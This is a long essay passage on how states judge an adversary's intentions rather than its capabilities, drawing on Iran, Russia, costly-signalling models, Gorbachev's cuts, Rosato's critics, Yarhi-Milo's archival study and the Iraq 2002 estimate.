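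Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb normally uses about 90. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by mid-May. By the agency's measure, that was enough for about nine bombs if enriched further.

How much the uranium stock reveals depends on which intentions an assessor is comparing. A government that wanted only electricity would have had very little reason to make uranium of this kind, so the stock was strong evidence against a purely civilian purpose. But a government that wanted only the option of a bomb, as a bargaining chip or a deterrent, would make much the same uranium as a government that had decided to build one. Between those two intentions the stock has a likelihood ratio near 1, so an assessor needs other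 evidence, such as work on the explosive parts of a warhead or an order from Khamenei.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June and said that Iran had been working on parts for a nuclear weapon. When reporters reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said, "I don't care what she said," and added that Iran had been very close to a weapon. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce one within weeks or months if it decided to finish assembling it. Many people took this as a reversal, but it could also be consistent with her March testimony, which was about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon rather than how quickly it could do so.

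Trump ordered American strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Someone could defend the strikes without believing that Khamenei had decided to build a bomb, if they thought that he might and that the last steps could be too quick and well hidden for anyone to stop. A stock of highly enriched uranium strengthens this precaution claim by shortening the time between a decision and a weapon. But the strikes also carried the usual risk of provocation. Days earlier, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials thought Iran's leaders were likely to move towards a bomb if the United States attacked Fordow, the enrichment plant under a mountain. On that view, the attack would reduce Iran's capability but increase its intention to rebuild it.

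### The years given for a Russian attack

European officials often name a year by which Russia could attack a member of NATO. Most of these dates are estimates of capability, and the conditions attached to them are often omitted.

The Danish Defence Intelligence Service published one of the most detailed timetables for Russia's military recovery in February 2025. It assumed that the war in Ukraine had stopped or frozen and that NATO did not rearm at the same pace as Russia. Russia could then fight a local war against one neighbouring country after about six months, a regional war around the Baltic Sea after about two years, and a large-scale war in Europe after about five, if the United States stayed out. These estimates concern how quickly Russia could rebuild and move its forces. On intention, the service judged that Russia would be more willing to use force if it saw NATO as militarily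 weak or politically divided, which implies that Russia would act when it saw an opportunity rather than on a fixed date.

In June 2025 Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said that Russia could be ready to use military force against the alliance within five years. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior officer, said Germany had to be ready by 2029. Both were trying to get governments to spend money, and it is reasonable to order ammunition based on when an army could attack. But people can easily turn "could be ready by 2029" into "will attack in 2029" without any new evidence about Russia's intentions.

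Estonia's foreign intelligence service assessed in its February 2026 annual report that Russia did not intend to attack Estonia or any other NATO member in the coming year, partly because European defence efforts forced the Kremlin to calculate its risks carefully. This is compatible with the Danish timetable, since Russia might have no intention of attacking this year and still be building forces that could attack in five years. The Estonian assessment leaves open what Russia would do if European defences weakened.

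The dates can also make Europe seem safer than it is. Russia may have enough forces for a small attack before it is ready for a large war. Concluding that Europe is safe until 2029 because Russia will not be ready for a large war before then would repeat the Israeli mistake of 1973. In October 2025 Martin Jäger, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, told a parliamentary committee that Germans must not sit back and assume that an attack would come in 2029 at the earliest. The next month General Alexander Sollfrank, who commanded Germany's joint operations, said that Russia could already launch a small attack on NATO territory at any time.

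### Planning on what an adversary could do

The best argument for planning on capability is about time. An adversary's intentions can change faster than its own forces, as Lin notes, and also faster than the defender's. A cabinet can change its mind in an afternoon, while Germany announced in 2023 that it would station a brigade in Lithuania and expected to have it fully ready only in 2027. A defender should prepare before it knows the adversary's decision if

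time needed to prepare > time between learning of the decision and the attack

In 1973 Israel's army was made up mostly of reservists, and calling them up in good order took a few days. Israel relied on a promise by Ze'ira's branch to give enough warning of an all-out war, but the Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. The warning came at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack. Ze'ira expected the attack at six that evening, but it began at about two, so Israel had less than ten hours. It had no properly detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular forces alone.

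The commission thought the army's chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of that week, to keep Israeli forces in proportion to the enemy's, and an extensive one by the morning of Friday, 5 October, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. Grabo makes the same criticism of the American advance towards the Chinese border in Korea in 1950. Commanders knew that large Chinese forces were nearby, but presumed that China would not intervene and made no defensive preparations. In both cases the officers in charge rejected a fairly modest precaution because they trusted an estimate of intention.

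Israel could not have kept all its reservists mobilized whenever Egypt had an army on the canal, because its economy would have stopped. A government has to ignore most of the capabilities it faces, and planning on capability alone gives it no way to decide which ones to ignore.

Judging an adversary only by its capabilities tends to exaggerate its strength. Lin, writing about cyberattack, explains that analysts who do this leave out the adversary's skill, and so assume that it will use every weapon perfectly. They know their own side better and expect it to perform about as well as it usually does. If the two sides are equal, the adversary will always look stronger.

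When both sides do this, they can arm without limit. Suppose that two security-seeking states each begin with a force of 100, that each overestimates the other by 10 per cent, and that each builds enough to match its estimate. The first builds up to 110. The second sees 121 and builds that, and the first then sees 133. By the time each has responded three times, the larger force stands at 177. Neither state ever wanted to attack, and each has watched the other grow by more than half for no reason it can see. (If a defender needs much less than its opponent to be safe, as in Jervis's second and fourth cases, the race dies out.)

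Scobell and He, in *Half right, all wrong*, argue that both alarmists and optimists in the American debate about China concentrate on what China can do and neglect what its leaders fear and want. In their account, Beijing is preoccupied with stability at home and sees American alliances and trade measures as attempts to contain it. It would prefer to gain Taiwan through economic incentives and pressure short of war, so people who treat its military build-up as proof of an imminent invasion may adopt policies that convince Beijing of American hostility.

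China's military build-up alone probably does not show that an invasion of Taiwan is coming. But the argument that China feels threatened and would prefer to get Taiwan without a war is less reassuring than it sounds. A government can feel threatened and still take territory, as Japan did. China could also prefer to avoid a war but plan to fight if pressure fails, and in that case Taiwan's defences affect what China decides.

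In early 2025, photographs appeared of new Chinese barges with long folding bridges, which could unload vehicles onto a beach without a harbour. They have few obvious uses in defending China. But a government that hoped to frighten Taiwan into a settlement would want them as much as one that planned to invade, since a threat to invade isn't very credible without the means to land. The barges are good evidence that Beijing wants the option of invading. An analyst trying to tell whether it had decided to invade would learn more from preparations it could not keep up for long, such as requisitioning ferries and stocking field hospitals with fresh blood.

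## Whether behaviour and costly signals can reveal intentions

If a state's geography and forces don't reveal its intentions, its behaviour might. Crowe looked at Germany's behaviour in 1907, when he reviewed twenty years of quarrels with it. But an expansionist state that is deterred can behave like a contented one for decades, and both will say they want peace. An assessor therefore needs to find behaviour that only one of them would choose, which is why scholars have studied costly signals so closely.

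### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two kinds of costly signal. *Sinking costs* means spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, that cannot be recovered whatever happens next. *Tying hands* means arranging to face a penalty later for going back on one's word. A leader who makes a threat or promise in public does this if voters would punish him for abandoning it, a penalty that Fearon calls an *audience cost*.

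Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping an ally is worth 50 to a committed government and 20 to a lukewarm one. Only the committed government would pay 30 to station a garrison there, so a garrison reveals an existing intention to defend the ally. A public pledge costs nothing when it is made, but it can change a government's intention. If defending the ally would bring losses of 40, the lukewarm government would end up 20 worse off by fighting and would rather back down. But if breaking its pledge would do its leader 30 worth of damage at home, it would do better to fight.

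In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds *instalment costs*, which a state continues to incur over time, and *reducible costs*, part of which it can later recover. In his experiments, all four mechanisms could make a message more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

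Costly signals mostly show that a state is willing to fight, and showing that it is harmless is harder. An expansionist state can spend money too, and the most convincing concession, giving up weapons, leaves a peaceful state exposed if its rival is hostile.

### How large a concession has to be

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the American political scientist Andrew Kydd found that such a concession can reassure the other state if trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present his model with simple numbers. Two states choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, say by cutting their forces, or to compete. Each knows its own type but not the other's.

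| Outcome | Value to a security-seeking state | Value to an expansionist state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It competes while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other competes | −1 | −1 |

Both types lose the same amount if the other side exploits them, but only the expansionist state prefers exploiting a partner to working with one. It will therefore always compete if the states meet only once. Let *t* be the probability that the rival is security-seeking, which Kydd calls trust. A security-seeking state should cooperate if

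2*t* − (1 − *t*) > *t*

which means that *t* must exceed one-half. Below that, two states that would both be glad to cooperate will compete.

Kydd's remedy is to add an earlier round in which the states face the same choice over something more or less important. The payoffs in that round are the numbers in the table multiplied by *α*, so an *α* of 0.5 makes the first concession half as important as the later one. Suppose each side takes a first-round concession as proof that the other is security-seeking, and cooperates in the second round only if the other made one.

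An expansionist state that concedes in order to deceive gives up *α* in the first round, whichever type its rival is. In return it has a probability *t* of meeting a trusting partner and gaining 2 by exploiting it in the second. It will refuse to concede if

*α* > 2*t*

A security-seeking state that concedes gains *α* + 2 over the two rounds if its rival is also security-seeking, and loses *α* if it is not. It will concede if

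*t*(*α* + 2) > (1 − *t*)*α*

When *t* is below one-half, the two conditions together require

2*t* < *α* < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

If each state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is security-seeking, the first concession must be between 0.4 and about 0.67 times as important as the second. The table shows what each type would gain or lose by conceding.

| Size of concession (*α*) | Security-seeking state | Expansionist state | Which would concede |
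|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.28 | +0.20 | Both |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.10 | Security-seeking only |
| 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.60 | Neither |

A small gesture, such as a navy delaying one warship or an AI company briefly pausing a training run, proves little because an ambitious rival could make it too. A very large gesture would be convincing, but a frightened state won't risk making one.

Some value of *α* satisfies both conditions as long as *t* is above zero. Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can find a way to reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range of suitable values narrows quickly as trust falls. At *t* = 0.1 it runs from 0.2 to 0.25, and at *t* = 0.05 only from 0.10 to about 0.11. A government would have to estimate its rival's fears and ambitions very precisely to choose a value within that range. Critics call this a "Goldilocks problem",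 since the concession must be neither too small nor too large.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model by having 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play it as a game for small sums of money. The players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was security-seeking, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 per cent of the smallest concessions and nearly 85 per cent of the largest. About half the players were security-seeking, so they were at most 1.5 times as likely as expansionists to make the smallest concessions, and between five and six times as likely to make the largest.

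Players correctly took concessions as evidence that their partner was security-seeking, but gave them too little weight. Under the model, two security-seeking players should always end up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Even with high initial trust and the best level of first-round stakes, they did so only 54 per cent of the time. Some players were more suspicious than the evidence justified. Among security-seeking players who should have conceded, those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who conceded.

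Ministers may reason better than students, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge. But the students knew the exact odds and payoffs, and no minister does.

### Gorbachev's tanks

On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever the West did. This was about a tenth of the total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika*. He also promised large cuts in equipment. *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), a memorandum from the US National Intelligence Council, compared his promises with what Soviet forces had done by 1 September 1989, not quite halfway through the two years.

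| | Promised cut | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Tank divisions in Eastern Europe | 6 | 3 |
| Tanks in Eastern Europe | 5,300 | up to 2,800 |
| Tanks from the Atlantic to the Urals | 10,000 of 44,000 | about 1,600 |
| Artillery from the Atlantic to the Urals | 8,500 of 52,500 | about 1,400 |
| Combat aircraft from the Atlantic to the Urals | 800 | about 530 |

The larger area includes the western Soviet Union, so a tank that moved from East Germany to a Soviet base west of the Urals left Eastern Europe but stayed in the larger area.

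A British minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that the Soviet cuts would reduce the Warsaw Pact's advantage in tanks and artillery from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard, 1988). A security-seeking Soviet government could therefore make them without much danger. An expansionist one might also have made them, since it would still have had far more tanks than NATO.

The kinds of unit Gorbachev promised to withdraw were better evidence of his intentions than the total numbers. They included assault-landing and river-crossing troops, which looked to NATO particularly suited to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*. An army that expects to defend its own side of a river has much less need of such troops.

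The cuts were also partly reversible. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* asked whether the tanks would be destroyed or moved. In January 1989 Soviet officials said that all the tanks leaving Eastern Europe would be destroyed, but the National Intelligence Council found that the tanks were replacing older models in the Soviet Union. Most of the departing divisions' artillery had stayed behind, and artillery battalions in the remaining divisions were growing from 18 guns to 24. The Council still expected the cuts to reduce Soviet offensive power in Eastern Europe very significantly, leaving a force capable of smaller attacks.

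The Council thought Gorbachev wanted to reduce the cost of defence and persuade NATO to relax its own efforts. An expansionist government short of money might have wanted both, intending to rearm once its economy recovered. The cuts were therefore weaker evidence of peaceful intentions than they would have been from a rich country, and some officials in the new Bush administration doubted Gorbachev's sincerity. Stronger evidence came late in 1989, when Moscow let its allied governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending troops. A state planning to attack westward would have been very unlikely to give up the territory it would attack from.

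Gorbachev had also freed dissidents, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1986. The West could not exploit this militarily, so even a fearful Soviet government could do it on a large scale without the risk that limits arms cuts in Kydd's model. But domestic reform reveals less about foreign aims, because a government might free its critics and still want its neighbour's land.

### Rosato's premises

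Rosato doubts that any of this can give a great power confidence in another's intentions. He argued the case in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* and summarised it in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Governments keep their plans secret. Even in a democracy only a handful of people know them, and those people can lie.
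2. A state's goals are hard to discover and would not settle its plans. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony, and a state that wants only security may seek it by eliminating a rival.
3. A shared ideology does not guarantee peace. In the First World War Germany fought Britain, France, Italy and the United States, all of which Rosato counts, with Germany, as liberal powers.
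4. Democracy does not guarantee it either, because leaders can use their authority and their access to secret information to get the policies they want.
5. Arms policy reveals little. Great powers rarely make deep cuts, since these would leave them vulnerable, and they cannot reliably distinguish offensive from defensive weapons.
6. Membership of international institutions reveals little, because nobody can force powerful states to obey the rules.
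7. Past behaviour is a guide only while a state has the same leader, with the same goals, in the same circumstances.
8. Present intentions do not bind future leaders, and even the same leaders may change their minds when the balance of power shifts.

Rosato adds that aggressive states have reason to look peaceful, and that peaceful ones may want to look aggressive to deter attack. He concludes that great powers unsure of each other's intentions will strengthen their forces and alliances, and so alarm one another. In 2015 he predicted an intense rivalry between the United States and China if China continued to rise.

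Rosato's point about future leaders is the hardest to answer, but some of his other premises are weaker. The German example works only if the Kaiser's government was liberal, although its chancellor answered to the emperor and not to parliament. Rosato also writes that the United Nations has not explicitly required members to renounce force, but its Charter obliges them to refrain from threatening or using force against other states. His claim that great powers can break such rules is stronger. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes institutions that commit a state from those that serve as costly signals. An unenforceable treaty may still be informative if an expansionist government would have had to give up too much to join.

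The rarity of deep arms cuts also supports Rosato's argument less than he suggests. If one in fifty security-seeking states makes such a cut, but only one in five hundred expansionist states does, a security-seeking state is ten times as likely to make one. Because these cuts are rare, assessors will seldom have this evidence, but it is valuable when they do.

### Near-certainty or a better estimate

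In *Correspondence* (2015), Charles Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato, and he answered them. Each of the four had defended at least one kind of evidence that Rosato rejects. Glaser and Kydd hold that states can reveal benign motives through arms policy and restraint. Glaser also argues that a state very unsure of a rival's motives may run less risk by trying to cooperate than by starting an arms race, since the rival might be harmless.

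Haas argues that leaders see more threat in states whose ideologies are further from their own. Owen argues that liberal states trust those they recognise as liberal. On Owen's account, the war with the Kaiser's Germany is a counterexample only if Germany's enemies regarded it as liberal. But both theories mainly explain why leaders feel threatened or reassured, and leaders can feel reassured by a state that means them harm.

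Rosato answered such critics at greater length in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book. It addresses six arguments: that states can sometimes get first-hand evidence of intentions; that declarations, interests and actions can each be a reliable guide; that several weak clues can add up to a strong one; and that states can judge future intentions too.

Several clues to a government's intentions are stronger evidence together than any one alone, provided they are independent. Five independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6. But clues about a single government, like the signs of a single mobilisation, are seldom independent. Gorbachev may have cut his army and left Afghanistan for the same reason, to save money.

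Much of the disagreement is about how much certainty a government needs. Rosato asks whether states can be confident that a rival is peaceful, and usually they can't. Glaser and Kydd ask whether a signal should change a government's beliefs enough to change its policy, and a signal can do that while leaving a great deal of doubt.

A signal can change which policy is better without making the government confident about the rival's intentions. With the invented costs in the earlier table, guarding was the better policy when the probability of an expansionist rival exceeded about 27 per cent. Suppose an assessor puts that probability at 60 per cent, and the rival then makes a concession that is five times as likely from a security-seeking state as from an expansionist one. The odds that the rival is expansionist fall from 1.5 to 0.3, a probability of about 23 per cent, so the government should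 now accommodate it.

The threshold was about 3 per cent when the loss from misjudging an expansionist state was 1,000. At that threshold, the concession would have to be nearly fifty times as likely from a security-seeking state as from an expansionist one to have the same effect, and few actions are that informative. Rosato's demand for near-certainty, like Mearsheimer's case for always competing, is therefore strongest where one mistake would be fatal.

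Yoder and Haynes call offensive realism, the pessimistic theory associated with Mearsheimer, incoherent as an account of rational states because such states could not ignore credible signals. That seems too strong, since a rational government could believe a signal, lower its estimate of the chance that the adversary is hostile, and still find the remaining risk too great.

A government that gave up on estimating intentions would also lose its basis for choosing a policy. Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, while dealing with an insecure one raises the security dilemma.

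### Supposed friends

Rosato's 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, tests his view on five relationships that others have described as trusting:

- Germany and Russia, 1871–90
- Britain and the United States, 1895–1906
- France and Germany, 1919–30
- Japan and the United States, 1919–30
- the Soviet Union and the United States, 1985–90

He argues that in every case the two sides remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security. These cases are a good test because they should be the hardest for his theory to explain. But continued competition does not show that beliefs stayed the same. Britain had withdrawn its last garrisons from Canada by 1906, which suggests that it had come to think an American attack unlikely, though it also wanted to concentrate its forces nearer home because of Germany.

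The two relationships of the 1920s best support his premise about future leaders. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Hitler took power in Germany in 1933. A French analyst who had judged German ministers perfectly in 1928 would have learned little about the German government of 1933.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disputes the conclusion of Jervis's 1978 article. Jervis thought the security dilemma was mild when defence had the advantage and defensive forces looked different from offensive ones. Rosato argues that great powers are always subject to the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security, though he grants that the intensity of this competition varies. Much of Jervis's argument can still apply to that intensity, because a government deciding whether to build two ships or twenty needs to know how dangerous its rival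 is likely to be.

### Leaders who can wait

Established powers have often tolerated a rising state without knowing what it would eventually want. In *Over the Horizon*, Edelstein attributes this to how far ahead their leaders look when making decisions. Leaders tend to put off dealing with a distant, uncertain threat and take the benefits of cooperation in the meantime.

Suppose containing a rising state would mean losing 10 today but would remove a 40 per cent chance of losing 100 in twenty years. A leader who discounts the future by 2 per cent a year values the expected future loss at about 27, and so chooses containment. A leader who discounts it by 8 per cent a year values the same loss at about 9, and so waits. Both leaders agree about the rising state's intentions, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that the one who waits trusts it more.

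According to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, Edelstein calls the choice of when to contain a rising state a "now-or-later dilemma". The state is easiest to contain while it is weak, but that is also when its intentions are least clear. By the time they are clear, it may be too strong. Edelstein examines Germany in the late nineteenth century, the United States around 1900, Germany between the world wars, and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War. Waiting turned out well for Britain in the American case but was disastrous in the case of interwar Germany.

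A rising state therefore has reason to keep its intentions vague. Edelstein and Rosato both cite the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to conceal one's capabilities and wait. Rosato thinks concealment makes other powers more suspicious and so more competitive, but Edelstein thinks uncertainty can lead them to cooperate until the rising state becomes assertive and they start to worry about the long term.

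Good behaviour by a state that is still growing is weak evidence of its intentions, because it has little to gain from an early fight, whatever it wants later. A similar difficulty came up in an August 2026 exchange about China's aims (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026, in *Correspondence*). One criticism was that even if Beijing's goals had not changed, its military activity and tolerance of risk had increased as its capabilities grew.

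## How leaders and intelligence agencies judge intentions in practice

A costly signal can change a government's policy only if somebody in the government notices and believes it. Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to find out which evidence leaders and agencies relied on. Her three cases are Britain's assessment of Nazi Germany in 1934–39 and the assessments of the Soviet Union by the Carter administration in 1977–80 and the second Reagan administration in 1985–88.

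She compared three explanations of how people judge an adversary's political intentions:

- The *capabilities thesis*: they judge by its military power, so a build-up makes it look more hostile.
- The *behaviour thesis*: they judge by costly actions other than arming, such as invading a weak country, leaving one, or joining a binding institution.
- The *selective attention thesis*, which is her own: leaders notice evidence that fits their existing beliefs, or that is vivid and personal, while intelligence agencies use the evidence they are organised to collect, which is mostly about weapons.

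Her first test was whether estimates of intention changed when the evidence did. An arms treaty, for example, should change estimates when it is signed if the behaviour thesis is right, but only once the missiles are gone or about to go if the capabilities thesis is right. Forces and behaviour can change in the same year, though, so timing alone may mislead. For her second test, she therefore looked at the reasons people gave in minutes, memoranda and private letters.

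### Chamberlain and the Chiefs of Staff

In September 1938 Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, and the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany to negotiate. Chamberlain wrote to his sister afterwards that Hitler's face looked hard and ruthless, but that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon" to keep a promise. He told ministers much the same, though some of them thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. In March 1939 German troops occupied most of what was left of Czechoslovakia.

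Sir Robert Vansittart, the most senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to overturn the settlement in Eastern Europe. He relied on German conduct, but also on Hitler's writings and German speeches and broadcasts. A government risks little by such talk, so according to the behaviour thesis Vansittart should have ignored it. But Hitler had less reason to sound harmless when addressing Germans than when he was alone with a British prime minister.

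Britain's Chiefs of Staff judged Hitler's intentions from German rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they repeatedly treated its unreadiness as a reason to think war unlikely. Germany went to war in September 1939. In 1973, Israeli analysts likewise thought war unlikely because Egypt lacked bombers.

The British case supports the selective attention thesis less strongly than it seems to, as Yarhi-Milo acknowledges. The Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs may have written about weapons simply because that was their job.

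Few officials say in advance what would change their minds, but Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, did. In July 1937 he wrote that he was disinclined to believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany went back on its 1935 agreement to limit its navy. Hitler renounced that agreement in April 1939, six weeks after German troops entered Prague. Naming such a test lets an assessor be proved wrong, but Henderson chose one that Germany could pass until very late.

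### Carter, Vance and Brzezinski

Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia fight Somalia in 1978, and three American leaders with the same information disagreed about what this meant. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought it was part of a larger Soviet plan. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were exploiting opportunities, and President Carter wavered but stayed closer to Vance's view. That February, Brzezinski had sent Carter a table sorting Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet forces, although their growth would have helped his case. In an earlier report, he had written that the military build-up mattered for American security but that he did not know the reason for it.

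The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. President Carter said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. Vance, his secretary of state, called it an aberration with a mainly defensive motive, and continued to see the Soviets as opportunistic long afterwards.

Yarhi-Milo attributes Carter's change partly to a sense of personal betrayal. Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and believed that they understood each other. It is hard to tell how much this feeling contributed to the change, because Carter also gave a reason that did not depend on having met Brezhnev. The Soviet army had invaded a nonaligned country, which Carter considered a radical departure from Soviet conduct since the Second World War.

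The intelligence agencies disagreed too. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic, while the military agencies thought it was expansionist. But they all based their judgments on Soviet military strength, and those that rated it higher also expected more aggression. In 1976 an outside panel called Team B had already accused the CIA of neglecting Soviet aims. *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions*, a chapter in Yarhi-Milo's later book, notes that most of the joint estimates from 1977 to 1980 dealt with Soviet strategic forces and military plans, and that political intentions played little part in them.

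Two agencies may disagree about an adversary's intentions because they disagree about its missiles. The missile estimates may not be independent evidence of intentions either. Yarhi-Milo found that analysts sometimes assumed hostile intentions when they projected Soviet forces, then cited those projections as evidence of future intentions. This circular reasoning can make analysts more confident without giving them any new information.

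### Two readings of Gorbachev

President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but in Moscow in May 1988 he said the phrase belonged to another time. The American defence establishment believed throughout these years that Soviet military power was still growing. If leaders inferred intentions from military capabilities, as the capabilities thesis claims, Reagan should have remained as worried as before.

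Some of Reagan's reasons fit the behaviour thesis. Gorbachev had accepted unequal cuts in medium-range missiles, begun to withdraw from Afghanistan and started to change the Soviet political system. But Reagan also cited his impressions from four summit meetings, and was struck that people on lists he had given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits. Moscow gave up almost nothing by issuing them, but they impressed Reagan because he had asked for them himself.

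The intelligence agencies saw the same concessions as tactical. They believed Gorbachev wanted calmer relations with the West so that he could repair the economy on which Soviet military power depended. They did not revise their estimates of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. That November, five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they still described the Warsaw Pact's intentions as hostile and warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

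The agencies' hypothesis was reasonable, since Gorbachev did need to save money, but it could explain almost any concession he made. An analyst who holds such a hypothesis should ask which concessions a scheming leader would refuse to make, and watch for them. Gorbachev's later troop cuts would have only partly passed this test, because they left the Soviet Union well ahead in tanks.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence until 1987, never changed his mind about Soviet intentions. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims.

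Reagan and Chamberlain both trusted the impressions they formed when they met their adversaries. Most people now think Reagan judged Gorbachev well, and everyone thinks Chamberlain was wrong about Hitler. Bayes' rule suggests that neither should have relied much on a meeting, because a leader who plans to deceive has good reason to seem frank. Suppose a sincere leader has an 80 per cent chance of making a good impression and a deceiver has a 60 per cent chance. A good impression then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, which would raise the probability that the leader is sincere from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent.

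Agencies may also defer to leaders' personal impressions of an adversary. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said that when he briefed the president, he had to acknowledge that Carter might understand Brezhnev better, having met him.

### How far the findings reach

Yarhi-Milo found strong support for the selective attention thesis and moderate support for the behaviour thesis among leaders. The capabilities thesis explained leaders' judgments poorly in all three cases but explained the agencies' judgments well. *Summary and Implications*, the last chapter of her 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary*, also considers a fourth explanation, based on the adversary's military doctrine, and again finds that selective attention explains the record better.

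She studied which evidence people used, not whether their judgments were right, since that would require knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders intended at the time. Her findings therefore give no reason to trust presidents over analysts, or the reverse. In all her cases, Western democracies were judging non-democracies, because the records of other governments are not good enough for this kind of work. Her cases therefore can't establish whether Chinese leaders and intelligence officers differ over American intentions in the same way.

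The thesis also makes less precise predictions about leaders than about agencies. It predicts that hawks will be slower than doves to accept reassurance, but as Yarhi-Milo says, it cannot predict when anyone will change his mind. At the start of Reagan's second term, his views were closer to Weinberger's than to those of George Shultz, his relatively moderate secretary of state. By 1988 he agreed with Shultz. Yarhi-Milo can point out that Reagan met Gorbachev far more often than Weinberger did and was unusually open to contrary information, but this explains the difference between Reagan and Weinberger only after the event.

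### Ten Latvian officials on Russia

*Identifying intentions* (Rostoks, 2017) reports how ten current and former Latvian decision-makers, including the foreign and defence ministers, said they judged Russia's intentions towards Latvia. Rostoks interviewed them in autumn 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea. He asked about nine indicators and gave each indicator one point for every official who considered it important and half a point for every partial or ambiguous answer.

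| Indicator | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Military capabilities | 10 |
| Military exercises | 9 |
| Breaking international norms and agreements | 8 |
| Government control over Russian society | 7.5 |
| Willingness to bear costs | 7 |
| Geographical location | 5.5 |
| Latvia's own vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Russian intelligence activity | 5 |
| Deception and lies | 5 |

The low score for lying makes sense under Bayes' rule. Most of the officials expected Russia to lie whatever it was planning, so they learned little about its plans from another lie. Two officials treated geography as a constant, and one thought Latvia's terrain would slow an invader.

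These officials gave capability more weight than Yarhi-Milo's leaders did, but Rostoks had asked them about it directly, and few defence officials would say that a neighbouring country's army doesn't matter. Carter and Chamberlain could have brought up weapons such as tanks in their papers without being asked, but mostly didn't. The scores also count how many people thought an indicator mattered, not how much it changed their views.

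Latvia's defence budget is better evidence that Russian capability alone was not enough to alarm its government. Russia was vastly stronger all along and had been modernising its forces since its war with Georgia in 2008, but Latvia kept defence spending below 1 per cent of GDP until 2015, even after its economy began to grow again in 2011. Latvia had planned to spend 2 per cent after joining NATO in 2004 but had not done so. The government renewed the pledge and raised spending only after it had seen Russia use those forces in Ukraine. The date on which a government begins to spend could therefore be better evidence of what it fears than its list of threats.

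Rostoks admits that this was an easy case, since almost everything Russia did in 2014 and 2015 looked threatening. Some officials may also have privately doubted that Russia would attack but preferred not to say so.

### From intentions to weapons: Iraq in 2002

American analysts also sometimes reason in the other direction and infer weapons from intentions. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, the agencies' most authoritative kind of report, they judged that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and was again making chemical ones, of which he probably had up to 500 tons. After the United States and its allies invaded the following March, investigators found no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpiles, and no substantial chemical ones.

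President George W. Bush appointed a commission to explain the error. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of 2005, analysts had very little reliable information, so they started from Saddam's record. He had used chemical weapons, hidden his programmes and obstructed inspectors. The agencies had also underestimated him before. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, then discovered after the Gulf War that it had been much closer to having one.

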